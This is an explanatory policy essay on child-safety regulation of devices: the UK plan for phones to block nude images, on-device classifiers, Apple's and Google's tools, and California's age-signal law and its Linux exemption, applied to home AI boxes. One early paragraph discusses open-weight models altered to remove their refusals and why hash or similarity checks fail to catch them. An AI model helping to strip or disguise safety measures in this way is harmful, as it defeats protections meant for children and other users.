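Lawmakers could copy the duty these laws place on sellers by requiring every home AI box to come with a filter model installed and switched on, while leaving the owner free to turn it off. Several filters fit easily on a 128 GB machine, so this requirement would pass a feasibility test today. Requiring the box to refuse every harmful request would fail the test, because even the best filters make mistakes.

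An equivalent of the library of forbidden designs would be much harder to build for a language model. A gun part has to fit the parts around it, so its shape can vary only so much before it stops working. But someone can ask a language model for the same fraudulent letter in thousands of wordings and in many languages. The wording also may not show whether a request is harmful. A burglar and a tenant who has lost a key can ask the same question about opening a lock, though only the tenant should get help.

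Weights are files, so a library might be better suited to recognising models than requests. The state could list the copies of open-weight models that people have altered to remove their refusals, and boxes could block them. Hashes would catch exact copies, but quantizing the weights differently or fine-tuning them slightly would produce a new hash. An altered copy can also be nearly identical to the legitimate model it came from, so a similarity test loose enough to catch new altered copies would probably block the original as well.

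A similar law for home AI boxes would also have to decide who is responsible. Every job on a 3D printer passes through firmware that usually comes with the machine. On a home AI box, the model weights may come from Alibaba, the chat program from a volunteer project and the operating system from another source, and the owner can replace any of them without telling the seller. Nvidia's mining limiter failed even though the company had far more control over its graphics cards than the seller of a home AI box would have over this software.

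Lawmakers would find it hard even to define a home AI box. A 3D printer is easy to recognise, but a home AI box is a computer with a lot of memory, and a Mac Studio bought to edit films can run the same models. A sales ban would have to cover most powerful computers, or buyers could avoid it by choosing a machine not advertised for AI.

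## Laws that put child protection into the device

New York and California want 3D printers to block some of what their owners try to print. Laws on children's devices are easier to enforce, because a parent usually buys the phone, sets it up and keeps the password. The British government plans to make phones and tablets block nude images unless users have proved they are adults. From 2027, a California law will require operating systems to give apps the user's approximate age.

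### Britain's three-month deadline

On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children taking, sending or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* covers devices already in use as well as new ones. If the companies did not act, the government would legislate. The penalties would include fines and possibly, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives.

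Apple and Google responded with proposals. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had developed operating system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude images (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She said they had also made progress on blocking such images on children's devices instead of only blurring them. Nandy gave no technical details and said the proposals did not match the scale of the problem.

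The government therefore promised a law. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, the block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps. It must be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may lift it. Ministers want a separate duty on apps that children use. If Apple and Google build the protections first, the government will reconsider whether it needs the law.

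Officials had begun drafting a bill but had no timetable, according to *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (Figueiredo, 2026). As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the bill or opened a consultation on it.

### How a phone recognises a nude image

A phone can check a picture without sending it anywhere. In outline:

1. Before the phone takes, shows or sends a picture, the operating system passes it to a *classifier*, a small AI model stored on the device.
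2. The classifier turns the picture into a grid of numbers and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain nudity.
3. The operating system compares the score with a threshold that the vendor has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold and the user is not a verified adult, the phone blurs or blocks the picture.

Like the text filters with fixed categories, the classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can classify a picture that nobody has seen before, such as a photo a child has just taken. In 2021 Apple announced a different system, which would have compared the hashes of users' photos with a database of known abuse images. Apple dropped it after protests from privacy advocates. The system could have found copies of known images but could not have stopped a child from making a new one.

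Recognising nudity is easier than recognising a fraudulent letter because the evidence is in the picture, but the classifier has no information about why someone took it. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports the companies' concern about ordinary pictures, such as holiday photos and those that patients send to doctors.

Live video is harder because the phone has to judge so many pictures. Suppose a video call runs at 30 frames per second and the classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless frame in 10,000:

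30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames per hour

108,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 11 false alarms per hour

The phone could wait for several flagged frames in a row before it cuts the call. That would prevent many false alarms, but the other person would see the first few frames of a real breach.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for the tools in this debate. The government cites HarmBlock, which checks images and live video on the device, as proof that blocking works. Richard Pursey, chairman of the British company SafeToNet, calls HarmBlock proven and tamperproof, but his company sells it. Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026) notes that HarmBlock's source code is not public. In November 2025 a minister said the government would keep gathering evidence on how well device-level controls work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2025).

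The government wants to make it "impossible" for children to take, see or send these images, but no classifier can meet that standard. A vendor facing fines for every missed image would lower the threshold for blocking, and the phone would then block more innocent holiday photos. Parliament should see measured rates of missed images and wrongly blocked photos before it decides how strict the law should be.

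### What Apple's and Google's tools do now

Apple's main tool is Communication Safety, which blurs pictures and videos that contain nudity and shows the child a warning. Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for iCloud accounts in the UK* reports that Apple switches it on automatically in Britain for everyone under 18 and for anyone who has not verified their age. The Online Safety Act did not require this. Google's equivalent, Sensitive Content Warnings, works in its own messaging app.

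| User | What the phone does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, under 18 | Blurs nudity and warns the child, by default | Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime video messages, contact pictures and Apple's photo picker |
| Apple, age not verified (UK) | The same as for a child | The same |
| Apple, verified adult | Warns about nudity only if the user turns this on | Set in the privacy settings |
| Google, child with parental supervision | Blurs nude pictures, but not videos | Google Messages |
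| Google, signed-in teenager without supervision | The same as for a supervised child | Google Messages |

Apple's list of places where Communication Safety works leaves out the camera, and Malwarebytes adds that the feature doesn't cover WhatsApp or Signal either. Apple lets other developers use its detector, and some apps now do. In TechRadar's *Apple's new child safety features don't get to where the harm is*, Pursey objects that this lets companies like Meta and TikTok decide whether to use it. SafeToNet would gain from a stricter rule, but the objection is correct because a child can be pressured in any app that sends pictures.

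Accounts differ on whether Apple's tool blocks nude images or only warns children about them. Nandy said it prevents children from receiving or sharing nude images in Apple's messaging and video apps. But iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* describes a warning that the child can dismiss to see the picture, without anyone being notified. Such a warning helps a child who opens an unwanted picture by accident, but it does much less for one whose blackmailer is telling them to tap through it, which is why the government wants a block.

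Some phones are too old for either tool. privacyx's *Scanning the Screen* quotes estimates that about 10% of Apple devices and 5% of Android devices in use worldwide lack the necessary software. HarmBlock would not cover all of these devices, because it works only on Android.

### How an adult would lift the block

Under the British plan, every phone would treat its user as a child until the user passed an age check. The government has not said which checks would count. Apple's existing check accepts government ID, payment details or other evidence, depending on the country. An adult who has none of these, or doesn't want to share them, would still be treated as a child.

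The check shows that an adult verified the account, but not who is holding the phone. The campaign group Big Brother Watch points out that children could easily use a device registered to an adult. In *DCMS*, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis (2026) asked Nandy what would stop a parent from letting a child use a phone under the parent's identity. Nandy replied that the government did not plan to penalise parents and expected some people to find ways around any system.

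This weakness is tolerable if the aim is to protect most children most of the time. A parent who hands down an old phone can set up a child's account on it, and probably will if the phone prompts them to. The block would fail for children whose parents don't set one up, and some of those children may need it most.

### The case for blocking and the privacy objections

The strongest evidence for the plan comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. Many of these images are "self-generated", meaning that the child was alone with a camera while the abuser was elsewhere, often using threats or manipulation. The IWF dislikes the term because it seems to blame the child. A block in the camera could prevent such an image from being made, instead of leaving websites to delete copies afterward.

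In 2024, 91% of reports contained at least one self-generated image, a figure Nandy misreported to Parliament as the share of images that are self-generated. IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) gives both measures for 2025. Self-generated material appeared in 266,397 of 311,610 reports, or 85%, but made up 25% of the individual images and 45% of the videos. Even a perfect block on every child's camera would therefore not have prevented most of the images, though preventing a quarter of them would still be an enormous gain.

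Sexual blackmail of children is also rising. A British service that helps children get intimate pictures of themselves taken down received 19 reports of it in 2022 and 394 in 2025. The service received more reports in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The phone is also one of the few places where anyone can check these pictures. Apps like WhatsApp and Signal use *end-to-end encryption*, which means only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message, while the company carrying it sees scrambled data. A phone can examine the picture before the app encrypts it, which is called *client-side scanning*.

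Privacy groups object to this. Signal argues that the government would decide what the scanner looks for, and that it could be made "to detect nudity today and political speech tomorrow". The Open Rights Group warns that ministers would extend the system once it existed. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considers client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but agrees that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

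The government's supporters have a good partial reply. As privacyx points out, earlier proposals for client-side scanning would have alerted the authorities to what the scan found, while the British plan would only block the picture. If nothing leaves the phone, nobody else learns what the picture showed. A minister also told the House of Lords that adults who verify their age could switch the detection off, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026).

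That reply doesn't fully answer Signal, because a later update could give the classifier new targets or add a reporting step. Owners could not inspect or refuse the change without giving up security updates. Parliament could reduce the risk by limiting the law to nudity and forbidding any report to a third party. A future Parliament could repeal those limits, but it would have to do so openly.

Adults must prove their age to use the off switch, or else let the phone scan their pictures. The government says companies must do this without collecting any data. Malwarebytes doubts that they can, since executives who might face prosecution will want records showing that the system worked. An age check could avoid keeping a copy of the person's ID, but somebody has to examine the evidence at least once.

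### California's age signal

Governor Newsom signed California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, on 13 October 2025. Google backed the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025). It does not require devices to scan anything. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed an amendment, AB 1856, which rewrote much of the act before it took effect. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) has the final version.

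The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a new computer or phone, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then places that person in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. For devices set up before 2027, the provider has until the end of June 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age.

Suppose a mother sets up a laptop for her twelve-year-old son and enters his age. He downloads a chat app. When he first opens it, the app must request the *signal*, a short message containing only his age bracket, and the operating system or app store sends back "under 13". From then on, the law treats the app's developer as knowing that he is under 13, even if the developer ignores the signal, so the developer can no longer claim not to know his age under other laws that protect children. If the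 developer has clear and convincing information of its own that the age is wrong, it must use that information instead.

Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. For an app that negligently failed to request the signal for 10,000 children, that would come to

10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

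Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

The law doesn't require anyone to check the age that the mother enters, so it intrudes on privacy much less than the British plan but is also much easier to evade. EFF still considers it unconstitutional, arguing that it will keep young people from lawful speech and services. The law doesn't order apps to block anyone, but a developer facing a penalty for each child may decide that turning children away is safest.

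Under earlier drafts of AB 1856, the signal would also have gone to browsers and websites (CalMatters, 2026), but lawmakers had removed that part by July.

### The dispute over Linux

Many home AI boxes run Linux, a family of free operating systems that anyone may copy and change. AB 1043 originally applied to whoever "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose computer. Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026) counted Linux distributions, the ready-to-install versions of Linux, among the systems the law covered.

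Linux developers objected that this made little sense for software without a commercial owner, according to TechRadar's *Linux backlash leads to California law change on age verification*. Apple can add an age question to every new iPhone, but a Linux distribution may be the work of volunteers in twenty countries. If they added the question, any user could publish a copy without it. The state would have trouble finding someone to fine, and a fine would not restore the question to that copy.

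The amendment exempts anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0, according to CyberInsider.

The wording may exempt more than lawmakers intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption covers the *entity* that distributes open software, and that a single open application seems to be enough to qualify. Microsoft and Google both publish open-source applications, so they could argue that they are exempt even for their closed products. The final text still contains this wording. A court would probably reject the argument because it would exempt the companies the law targets, but no court has ruled on it.

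It is less clear whether the law covers systems that mix open and closed software. SteamOS, which the games company Valve builds on Linux, comes with Valve's closed app store. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* reports that SteamOS could still fall under the law. Nvidia's DGX Spark may raise the same question, since its version of Linux includes some of Nvidia's closed software. The law covers a Mac Studio or a Windows machine unless the broad reading of the exemption prevails.

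Even on those machines, the signal goes only to applications. A downloaded language model cannot run by itself, so it probably doesn't count as an application under the law. The chat program might have to check the user's age, but the website that supplies the weights probably would not.

### Why phones are easier than home AI boxes

Apple's and Google's systems run most of Britain's smartphones, so the government can change what those phones do by putting pressure on two companies, both of which can update phones that people already own. California's 3D printer regulators, by contrast, have to deal with many manufacturers and with hobbyists who build their own machines. On iPhones, secure boot also keeps a child from replacing the operating system with one that lacks the block. Android is more open, and privacyx expects a greater risk there of software that gets around the block.

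A teenager is often in charge of a home AI box, because in many families they are the one who knows how to install Linux and download a model. If the teenager sets up the box, they choose the administrator password and can enter any age they like. They may then have more control over the machine than their parents, even if the parents paid for it. Under California's law, the account holder is supposed to be an adult or the user's parent, but the computer can't detect who is typing.

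The parents could take back the password and give the teenager a limited account, which would make a filter on the box work again. They would need to know this is possible and then maintain the box themselves. A teenager who installed the software could also reinstall it while the parents were out.

A shared box can send apps the wrong age even when a parent runs it. California's signal describes one main user per device, but a machine like Panda's serves the whole household. If the main user is the mother, an app on the box receives "18 and over" even when her twelve-year-old is using it. The law creates no liability when someone other than the main user is on a shared device. A vendor could give each family member an account with its own age bracket, but the law does not require one for everyone who connects.

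The British block might not apply to the box. The June plan covers smartphones and tablets, and by September the government had not decided which devices the law would cover. If a child used a phone to view a nude picture stored on the box, the phone could still block it, because its classifier checks pictures before showing them. If the child used a monitor plugged into the box, nothing would check the picture unless someone with the administrator password had installed a classifier. The plan covers only images, so the phone would still show any text the box's model wrote.
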